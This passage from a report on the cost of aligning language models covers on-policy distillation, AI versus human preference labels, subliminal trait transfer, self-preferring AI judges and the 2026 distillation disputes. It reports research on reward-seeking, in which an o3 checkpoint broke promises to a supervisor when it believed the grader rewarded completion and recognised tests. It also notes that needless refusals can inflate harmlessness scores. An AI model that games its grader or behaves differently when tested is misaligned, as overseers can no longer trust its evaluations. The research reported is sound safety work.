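The standard method keeps the teacher running throughout training, which ties up chips. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, remove this cost for mathematics and coding. The SFT model writes one answer to each prompt before training begins, the teacher grades all of them once, and the student trains on the stored results. With a student of 8 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, this took 30 GPU-hours instead of 120:

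- Writing the answers: 10
- Grading them: 4
- Training the student: 16

The student scored 69.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.5% with the standard method. The 30 hours cost $84 at $2.80 an hour. The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on one server with eight H100s, where the standard method ran out of memory.

Storing the answers works because the student doesn't change much during this stage. At the start, the stored answers are exactly what the student would write. Wu and colleagues prove that the error in each update starts at zero and stays small as long as the student stays close to the SFT model. The method is harder to use when the student has to change a lot. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines it on one such kind of task, searching for information over many steps.

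The $84 and 30 hours cover only the student's last six points of improvement. The SFT stage, which isn't in the cost breakdown, had already brought it to 63.7%. If that stage was similar to Thinking Machines Lab's training on 400,000 examples, it would have taken about 260 GPU-hours for the student alone.

Wu and colleagues also found that the same teacher should write the SFT answers and grade the later ones. When they switched teachers between the stages, the 8-billion-parameter student lost 3.7 points with the standard method and 6.8 with the stored answers. This weakens the case for free datasets, because the model that wrote the answers is often not the one a team wants as its grader. Thinking Machines Lab used different teachers for the two stages in its experiment.

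Self-distillation does without a separate teacher. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information. According to *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026), this is typically the correct result or a solution that has passed a check. For a model with 8 billion parameters, self-distillation reduces the computing from 128 billion to 80 billion FLOPs per token, plus the computing needed to read the longer prompt. For alignment, the extra information could be a list of written principles, much as in SELF-ALIGN. However, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks the method can damage the student's thinking at the points where the student is least certain how to continue.

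A team can also run reinforcement learning on a small model, where rollouts take little computing, and use the result to teach a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) both take this approach. By the FLOP rules, each token of reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about a fifth as much computing as on an 8-billion-parameter model.

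*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also tested its method in the usual direction, from a teacher of 8 billion parameters to a student of 1.7 billion. The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 10% to above 41% within 150 updates, while GRPO brought it to only 35% after 240. But the teacher, almost five times as large, had already gone through 105 GRPO updates, so the method probably doesn't save computing overall when it trains only one student.

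### When on-policy distillation fails

A higher-scoring teacher model does not always produce a better student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried four teachers on the same student, a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. The teacher with the highest scores, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its grades separated the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A very capable teacher may assign a low probability to everything a weak student writes, even the correct parts.

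*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for success. The teacher and student should reason in similar ways, and the teacher should know something the student doesn't. In one of its tests, also with a 1.7-billion-parameter base model as the student, a teacher trained with GRPO worked better than one with higher benchmark scores, apparently because its token choices overlapped more with the student's. GRPO produced the worst teacher in the other study, so a team can't reliably pick a teacher from its scores or its training method and has to try several on a small scale first.

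Training can also stall. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs, across several models and tasks, in which the loss stopped falling while the student was still far from the teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation on a set of logic puzzles improved at first, but collapsed midway and never caught up with the teacher. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists causes of such failures, including students that write text too unfamiliar for the teacher to judge reliably, and a student and teacher that split words into different tokens.

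An estimate of computing needs should include failed runs. If a team tries three teachers and only one works, distillation at Qwen's 1,800 GPU-hours per run takes 5,400 GPU-hours in total. That is still less than a third of what a single reinforcement learning run took, and reinforcement learning often doesn't work the first time.

### Does the saving carry over to alignment?

All the comparisons between on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning so far use problems with checkable answers. The closest evidence about alignment is an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab built an assistant for its own staff. The lab trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on internal documents. The model learned the documents but became worse at following instructions, even when ordinary chat data made up 30% of the training data.

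The company then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. IF-eval measures how well a model follows instructions, and the other test contained questions about the company's documents.

| Model | Company knowledge | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
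| The same, after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in the mixed training, and the model kept its new knowledge. This is useful for adapting an aligned model to a new field. But the experiment restored behaviour that the teacher had already learned through reinforcement learning, rather than aligning a model for the first time. IF-eval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, and doesn't measure honesty, tact or the refusal of dangerous requests. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't report how much computing RLHF would have needed for the same task.

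Qwen3's results for its finished models support the same conclusion. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which partly used a reward model trained on human preferences, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 78.4% to 85.0%. The 8-billion-parameter model skipped this stage and learned from larger Qwen3 models, yet it also scored 85.0%. On Arena-Hard, which approximates human preferences on open-ended requests, the smaller model scored 85.8 and the larger one 93.8. Some of that gap must come from the difference in size, but how much is unknown without an 8-billion-parameter model trained by RLHF for comparison.

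Distillation should also somewhat reduce the computing needed for alignment, because it grades each token, while a reward model gives one score for a whole answer. NVIDIA evidently found the method practical, since it distilled an alignment teacher trained with RLHF into Nemotron 3.5 Super.

Distillation may save less computing in alignment than in mathematics, however, because the answers are shorter. The FLOPs in Thinking Machines Lab's table imply answers of roughly 4,000 tokens, while Mao and colleagues limited theirs to 256 tokens for dialogue and 72 for summaries. With 72 tokens, a teacher gives 72 grades where a reward model gives one score, which is a much smaller advantage than 4,000 to one. Short answers also reduce the computing that reinforcement learning needs, which may partly explain why Hu and colleagues needed 730 GPU-hours for PPO and Qwen needed 17,920 for mathematics and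 coding.

Even a tenfold saving in computing would matter little to a team that buys human labels. By Roitman's figures, it would cut the computing cost of a 70-billion-parameter run from $9,600 to $960, and the $8,640 saved is less than 2% of a $500,000 labelling contract. Computing is a much larger share of the bill for a team that uses AI labels. If 30,000 labels from GPT-6.2 Sol cost $136 in total, the same saving would cut the team's bill from about $9,700 to $1,100.

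## Whether cheaper labels give an equally well-behaved model

Buying preference labels from a model instead of from people can save a team more money than any change in how it uses its chips, but only if the finished model behaves equally well. On ordinary tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, models trained on model labels usually come close to those trained on human ones. Those tests can miss faults that a student picks up from its teacher or judge, and testing for them costs extra.

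### The same answers, labelled twice

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They took preference data that people had already labelled, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had PaLM 2 Large relabel the same pairs. For each task they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small by reinforcement learning.

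Human raters compared the two copies' answers with each other and with those of the SFT model that both copies started from. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers. For harmless dialogue, they judged each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many pairs were equally safe.

Reinforcement learning had made the answers longer, and people tend to prefer longer answers. The SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, while those of the other two models averaged just over 160. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the result for answers of equal length.

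| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to SFT | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, preferred to SFT | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue, rated harmless | 88% | 76% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

Length accounts for more than half of both models' lead on summaries, but it hardly changes how the two compare with each other. When raters compared them directly, they preferred the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpfulness. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

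The only clear difference is in harmlessness, where AI labels did better. Compared with the SFT model, whose answers were harmless 64% of the time, AI labels produced twice the improvement that human labels did. But the raters judged only whether an answer was harmful, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. Some of the gain could therefore come from needless refusals.

Reward models trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human judgements less often than those trained on human labels on every task: 74% against 79% for summaries, 68% against 76% for helpfulness and 70% against 72% for harmlessness. Yet the final models trained with AI labels were as good or better. Of two sets of AI labels for summaries, the one that produced the more accurate reward model produced the worse final model. To judge cheap labels, a team therefore has to train a model on them and test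 it, not just measure how often the labels agree with people.

A smaller judge costs less and makes more mistakes. PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs and Extra-Small on only 63%. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, Extra-Small again chose the summary in the same position 56% of the time. Even so, people preferred the model trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time.

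These results come from small models and short tasks from 2023, and the judge was usually much stronger than the student. A laboratory that wants to train its best model further has no such judge. The human labels compared answers from older models, but a team buying labels today would collect them on its current model's answers. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

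### AlpacaFarm: good for ranking methods, weaker for training

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found a gap where Lee and colleagues found none. They built 13 simulated labellers from several OpenAI models and different prompts, mainly so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply. They reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers. Before the random reversals, the simulated labellers agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single person.

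The simulator ranked methods in nearly the same order as people did. Dubois and colleagues ranked eleven systems twice, once using simulated feedback for training and evaluation and once using human feedback for both. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.94 for the systems they had trained themselves. A research group can therefore compare methods in simulation and pay people only for the final run.

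The simulated labels worked much less well for training a finished model. The table shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, the model whose outputs were used to train Alpaca.

| Training | Preferred by people |
|---|---|
| SFT, then PPO on human labels | 55% |
| SFT, then PPO on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT only | 44% |
| SFT, then PPO on the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

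Training on GPT-4's labels improved the model about half as much as training on human labels did. Training on the noisy labels didn't improve it at all, although they had been better for comparing methods. People's inconsistency makes a reward model less accurate, so a model trained against that reward model for too long starts to get worse. The noisy simulation reproduced this decline and the single GPT-4 prompt didn't, so the GPT-4 labels were misleading as a simulation of people but better for training a model.

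The five-point gap between human and GPT-4 labels is only about two standard errors. The same small pool of crowdworkers seems to have supplied the human labels and the final ratings, so the human-labelled model may have learned the preferences of the people who later rated it. Those crowdworkers tended to prefer long answers, and PPO more than doubled the average length.

The 50-to-1 ratio applies only to labels. In a summary of *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues put the whole simulated procedure at under $200: about $70 for labels and automatic evaluation, $63 for training the SFT and reward models, and $63 for PPO. In the human version, labels cost about $3,000 and one evaluation cost $242, more than the entire simulated run. Adding the same $126 for training brings the human total to nearly $3,370, or 17 times as much as the simulated one.

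### Equal budgets

A team with a fixed budget may care less about the price of a label than about how much the next hundred dollars improves the model. Kang, Xu and Ritter (2023) tested this in *Distill or Annotate?* on six language tasks, such as checking facts and recognising paraphrases, none of which was an alignment task. They wanted to produce a good small model, T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters.

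Both strategies began with the same human labels, usually 1,000 or 5,000. The first used the remaining money to buy more human labels, at 13 to 37 cents each, and trained the small model directly on the labels. The second used it to rent chips for fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter teacher on the initial labels, then training the small model to match the teacher's probabilities on unlabelled text. Kang and colleagues left out engineers' salaries, which they treated as a fixed cost.

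Distillation did better in nearly every case. On four tasks, human labels could match it, but at a much higher price. These prices exclude the cost of the initial labels.

| Task | Distillation | Human labels for about the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding named items in text | $502 | $1,300 |
| Checking facts | $101 | $1,032 |
| Recognising paraphrases | $161 | $1,980 |
| Answering questions | $148 | $3,321 |

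Human annotation gave better results than distillation when fine-tuning the teacher used up most of a small budget. With 5,000 initial labels and $100 to spend on the first task in the table, the team could afford to distil on only 7,000 unlabelled examples, and the student scored 65.3, compared with 68.2 from buying more human labels. With $200, the team could use 30,000 examples, and distillation scored three points higher than annotation. For question answering with 10,000 initial labels, $50 didn't cover the teacher's training.

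With no limit on spending, human labels also gave better results than distillation on those four tasks. Spending $17,443 on paraphrase labels raised the small model's score to 87.5, compared with 80.9 for distillation. The teacher scored only 84.5, which limited what the small model could learn from it. On the other two tasks, training on all the available human labels still did not beat distillation.

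Human labels were useful in both strategies, because the teacher learned from them too. When Kang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label data for two of the tasks, at 5 to 7 cents a label, the results were much worse than when they spent the same money distilling their own teacher. For alignment, this suggests that a modest set of good human labels may help a small model more if a larger model learns from them first, though the researchers did not test refusals or honesty.

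### Copying style and copying knowledge

Alpaca's near-tie with its teacher suggested that imitation could cheaply produce a comparable model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at first got the same impression. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

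Tests of knowledge gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model answered 20% correctly, its imitator 15% and ChatGPT 31%. The imitator had learned ChatGPT's style rather than its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. The base model used an authoritative tone in 57% of its answers and the imitator in 98%. Crowdworkers without special knowledge often missed errors written in that tone, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same pattern.

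Much of what a team wants from alignment training is a manner of responding, and the imitation models did learn to decline toxic requests as ChatGPT does. Their output became less toxic as the researchers added imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation is an effective way to avoid paying for annotation if the base model is already strong. But a model that sounds certain when it is wrong does not meet the standard of honesty in *A General Language Assistant*, and that failure did not show in the cheap ratings.

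Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better even then. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27% on that benchmark, most of the way to ChatGPT's score.

Later results have overturned the broader claim that students gain little ability from distillation. On-policy distillation made Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model much better at competition mathematics, and its science score also rose, although the training prompts covered only mathematics and coding. By then, base models had become much stronger, which Gudibande and colleagues had identified as the main requirement, and teachers wrote out long reasoning for students to learn from. Datasets had also grown. OpenThoughts 3 is more than 60 times the size of Gudibande and colleagues' largest imitation set.

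These gains are in reasoning, which a student model can improve with practice. They don't show that a small model can learn all the facts a large one knows. The warning about evaluation still applies, because a team that checks a distilled assistant only by asking people which answer they like will mostly measure style.

### Newer comparisons

Recent work hasn't replaced Lee and colleagues' experiment with a larger one of the same kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still cites it for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. The review also warns that a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort the goal the model learns.

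A reward model's score gaps stand for log odds, so the effect of a biased judge is easy to work out. If the judge's log odds differ from people's by an amount b for every extra hundred words, then

AI-trained score = human-trained score + b × length in hundreds of words.

Reinforcement learning then lengthens the answers until the penalty for diverging from the SFT model stops it. A bias that affects few labels can therefore change the finished model a lot.

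Whether label quality matters also depends on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to label preference pairs at almost no cost. In a small human evaluation on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, models trained on these labels with IPO, a variant of DPO, beat models trained on the 50,000 original labels. With DPO, models trained on the classifier's labels lost to those trained on the original labels but clearly beat those trained on random labels. DPO was the method most sensitive to label noise.

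AI judges and people tend to agree on whether training helped. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four AI judges preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning in 63.3% of cases and its earlier version in 13.3%. Human raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the earlier version in 8.7%, with many more ties. The AI judges seem to have found differences in some cases where people saw none, though the test was small and the human raters were not experts.

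Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methods sections gave no figures for agreement between annotators. If annotators often disagree with each other, a cheaper label that differs from theirs isn't necessarily wrong.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

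Some faults come from the teacher and leave no visible trace in the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered one such effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the standard experiment:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example with an instruction to love cats.
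2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
3. A student model trains on the numbers and never sees the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the cat.

Misaligned behaviour can pass to a student model in the same way as a harmless trait like a love of cats. Reading or filtering the data doesn't prevent this, because the data contains no bad content to find.

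The main condition for a trait to transfer is that teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues considered this necessary for number data. In later experiments, traits transferred weakly between different base models, and more strongly when the teacher answered ordinary instructions instead of listing numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues write in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that those answers may contain subtle hints of the trait.

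How often this happens in practice is disputed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small addition to each weight matrix:

new weights = old weights + (α / r) × B × A

Here α sets the size of the change and r, the rank, sets how many directions it can take. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,192. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instruction given before a conversation. One student named the wolf 9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% without one.

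Feng and colleagues dispute the pattern. For each rank, they chose the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly, and they found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Because they chose the learning rate this way, 87% is close to a worst case. Transfer increased with more data, and full fine-tuning needed far more data than low-rank training to show it.

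If they are right, two common ways of cutting costs, LoRA and large synthetic datasets, raise the risk. LoRA is popular with small teams because it reduces the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter model from 126 GB to little more than 14 GB. Large synthetic datasets are attractive because each example costs little. A team could reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from another model family, but on-policy distillation seems to work best when the teacher and student reason in similar ways.

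Some cheap alignment methods rely on the same mechanism. Hu and colleagues point out that the standard experiment is a special case of training a model to behave as if an instruction were still in its prompt. SELF-ALIGN did this deliberately with 16 principles. The method transfers whatever was in the teacher's prompt, including anything the developer overlooked.

Detecting a teacher's trait in the training data may take fairly little compute. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that would make the data most probable. In theory, the best possible prompt is the one the teacher had. In 18 of 20 runs, SALVE found a prompt that named the right animal, while seven standard search methods never did. The search scores 64 candidate prompts on 256 examples in each of 12 rounds. At an assumed 250 tokens per example and 7 billion parameters, that takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs,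 or half a GPU-hour, plus the compute for an initial training step. The theory applies to a teacher whose trait came from a prompt, so finding no trait doesn't rule out one that came from the teacher's own training.

Anthropic researchers reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass an ordinary safety filter and still make a model misaligned.

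### Judges that favour their own answers

A team that uses the same model to label its training data and grade the result may not notice how the labels affected the trained model's behaviour. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Every model favoured its own answer, ranking it on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Neither the quality of the answer nor knowing which model wrote it explained the difference.

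Measuring this bias takes some care, because a good model should rate its own good answers highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted outside score:

self-preference = judge's score for its own answer − trusted score for the same answer

A judge that gives its own answer 8 and a rival's 6 is not showing favouritism if the trusted score for its own answer is also 8. Checking for favouritism therefore requires trusted scores, and getting them usually means paying for more judgements.

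Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having judges score selections instead of written answers. Self-preference disappeared when nothing showed who had made each selection. When labels were added, judges raised their scores for selections marked as their own and lowered them for those marked as another's, whether or not the label was true. The medical result probably reflects a bias toward a familiar style, which hiding the author's name doesn't remove.

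Reward models show a related tendency. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models were much worse at picking the better story when a person had written it and a model had written the alternative. The benchmark always counts the human story as better in such pairs, so some of the errors it counts could be reasonable disagreements. Still, training a student with such a reward model would push it towards machine-like prose, and a judge of the same kind would score that change as an improvement.

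The cheapest remedy is to add a second judge from a different model family than the teacher. At a few cents or less per judgement, this adds little to the total cost. It won't detect a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for longer answers, so some human ratings are still needed.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also produce a model that behaves well in order to get a high score. It acts the same as a model that tries to do what its developers intend, for as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

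Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model ignores the grader, the first copy should break the promise no more often than the second.

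Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, so it looked very honest only when it believed honesty would score well.

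This run trained o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so it provides little evidence about how RLHF and AI feedback compare. But a reward model is also a grader, whether people or an AI supplied its labels. Distillation from finished answers may have an advantage because it uses no grader while training the student, though the student could still copy the habit from a teacher that acquired it.

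Ordinary evaluation can't detect the problem, because a model that seeks approval will also seek it from the evaluator. The better test is expensive. Each comparison in Højmark and colleagues' main coding experiment required six fine-tuned copies of each version and about 25,000 test answers. Some models also recognised the set-up as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

### What is left of the saving after checking

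How much checking costs depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that people prefer one model to another, a team needs roughly

number of comparisons = 2 ÷ d²

where d is the distance from an even split. A 55% preference takes about 800 comparisons, which is almost exactly the size of AlpacaFarm's evaluation. A 52% preference takes 5,000, and a 51% preference takes 20,000. Rare failures need their own test. If a model gives no dangerous answer in 3,000 attempts, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate on such prompts is below 0.1%.

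Suppose a team needs 30,000 preference labels, and every human judgement costs $1. GPT-6.2 Sol with short explanations would supply the labels for $136.

| Item | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 preference labels | $30,000 | $136 |
| 1,000 human labels to audit the AI judge | – | $1,000 |
| 5,000 human comparisons with the previous model | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Human review of 3,000 safety tests | $3,000 | $3,000 |
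| **Total** | **$38,000** | **$9,136** |

Labels from the model are 220 times cheaper than labels from people, but using them makes the whole project only about four times cheaper. The project still saves $28,864, nearly all of the $29,864 saved on labels. Searching the data for hidden traits and adding a second AI judge would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars more. Most small teams could not run the test for reward-seeking, but it would be needed with either kind of reward model.

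The saving disappears for small datasets. If the team needed only 1,000 labels, the audit would cost as much as buying them all from people. The saving also disappears if the team wants to prove that its AI-labelled model is as good as a human-labelled one, because the team would have to buy human labels to train the second model.

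## Who pays for the teacher and who may use it

AI labels and teacher answers cost little partly because someone else has already paid for the model that writes them. The SELF-ALIGN paper objected that Alpaca's $600 cost figure left out what OpenAI had spent on the teacher. The usual reply is that money already spent should not affect the next decision.

### One team's cost and everyone's cost

A team deciding what to buy today can ignore what the teacher cost to develop. If a university group can spend either $500 on a teacher's answers or $30,000 on human labels, OpenAI's past spending is the same whichever it chooses, so only the two prices and the quality of the results matter. The price per token may cover part of the teacher's development, but the $500 already includes that.

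The cost of distillation to the field as a whole includes the cost of the teacher. Suppose one laboratory spends $10 million on human data for a teacher, and 1,000 teams then distil from it for $1,000 each. Each team reports a cost of $1,000, but the total is $11 million, or $11,000 per student. If each team instead signed its own labelling contract for $500,000, the total would be $500 million. If the students behave as well as models trained on those labels, distillation is about 45 times cheaper when the teacher is included, rather than 500 times.

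The reply also applies only to a teacher that already exists. A team that plans to distil again next year relies on somebody to pay for next year's teacher and to let others use it.

### How many students justify a teacher

A laboratory that has to train its own teacher can spread the cost over all the students it distils:

**cost per student = teacher cost ÷ number of students + cost of distilling each one**

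The teacher pays for itself once this falls below the cost of training a student directly. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

**number of students > teacher cost ÷ (direct cost − distillation cost)**

Qwen3's figures for mathematics and coding provide two of the three numbers. Reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model took 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation took 1,800. Alibaba didn't report the teacher's cost, so assume that a 32-billion-parameter teacher needs four times as much reinforcement learning as the small model, or 71,680 GPU-hours. Then

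71,680 ÷ (17,920 − 1,800) ≈ 4.4

and the teacher first pays off with the fifth student.

| Students | GPU-hours per student with a teacher | GPU-hours per student trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73,480 | 17,920 |
| 2 | 37,640 | 17,920 |
| 4 | 19,720 | 17,920 |
| 5 | 16,136 | 17,920 |
| 10 | 8,968 | 17,920 |

With five students, the laboratory saves 8,920 GPU-hours in total, or about $25,000 at $2.80 an hour. If half of its distillation runs fail, it uses 3,600 GPU-hours for each successful one, and the break-even point rises to six students. But if the laboratory would have trained the teacher anyway to sell access to it, distillation saves money from the first student.

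Human labels change the break-even point only if training models directly requires more of them than training a teacher does. Suppose a laboratory spends $500,000 on preference labels and trains a reward model that works equally well for every model it makes. The labels cost the same whether it trains one teacher or trains each model directly, so the break-even point stays at five students. If each model needs new labels on its own answers, a teacher costs about $700,000 and a directly trained student about $550,000, and the teacher pays off with the second student. Preference labels go out of date as a model changes, so the break-even point for alignment probably lies between two and five students under these assumptions.

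### What happens in pretraining

The most thorough study of this trade-off concerns pretraining, the stage before alignment. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some experiments they varied the student's size and training data while keeping the same teacher, and in others they varied only the teacher. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, and the researchers measured how well each student predicted text it hadn't seen.

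From these runs they fitted a formula that predicts a student's error to within about 1%. A teacher's size and training data mattered only through the teacher's own error, so two teachers that predict text equally well produce equally good students. A better teacher helps until it becomes too hard for the student to imitate, and then the student gets worse.

Busbridge and colleagues then used the formula to ask whether a fixed amount of computing goes further in distillation or in ordinary training. The answer depends on who has paid for the teacher:

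- If a good teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student as long as the computing budget stays below a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Above it, ordinary training does at least as well.
- If the developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a better student.
- If the teacher will serve many students or has another use, distillation can again be more efficient.

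For a student of up to about 3 billion parameters and a total of up to about 10²¹ FLOPs, the best split used most of the compute to train the teacher. A team given that teacher for free would report only the small remainder.

These results don't transfer directly to alignment. In pretraining, a developer without a teacher can train on web text that costs almost nothing. In alignment, the alternatives to a teacher are human feedback and reinforcement learning, both expensive, so distillation may stay worthwhile at larger budgets. Predicting text well is also a different goal from being honest or refusing dangerous requests.

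### What closed providers allow

Paying for a teacher model's answers doesn't necessarily give a team the right to train its own model on them. As of 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google prohibited customers from using a model's output to build competing models. Alpaca's developers ruled out commercial use of their model in 2023, partly because OpenAI's terms contained such a clause.

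It isn't always clear which models count as "competing". A general assistant for sale clearly competes with ChatGPT, but a model that sorts a hospital's own messages probably doesn't. An assistant that a university publishes for anyone to download is a less clear case, and the university would be wise to get written permission. Preference labels and scores are output too, so the restriction can affect AI feedback as well as distillation from answers.

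Providers also decide who may become a customer. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it offers no commercial access to its model Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities, which an interface that returns only text doesn't supply. Thinking Machines Lab provides them through Tinker for the open models it hosts, but by June 2026 it had retired both the teacher and the student from its original experiment. It updated its instructions to use newer Qwen models. A team mid-project would have had to switch models too, unless it had its own copy of the weights.

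### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, interpreting images |
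| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Most of this was capability data. DeepSeek's grading requests used Claude as a reward model, which is a form of AI feedback. Anthropic also saw requests for harmless rewordings of questions about dissidents and party leaders, and thought DeepSeek was probably training its models to steer conversations away from such subjects. Training on these examples from Claude would also be alignment, but to a different set of rules.

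Anthropic didn't say what the campaigns cost. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, puts the price of Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, 16 million exchanges would cost about $700,000 at those prices, not much more than one contract for human preference labels. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges produced 300 million tokens, less than the open Tülu 3 dataset, and MiniMax's produced 26 billion.

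Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't published the underlying records, it has a commercial interest in the matter, and it used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. But other American organisations have made similar accusations. Defense One (2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI told members of a House committee it had seen signs of DeepSeek using disguised methods to distil its models.

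In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee responded by advancing the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo on the subject. The White House also promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports to a company, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

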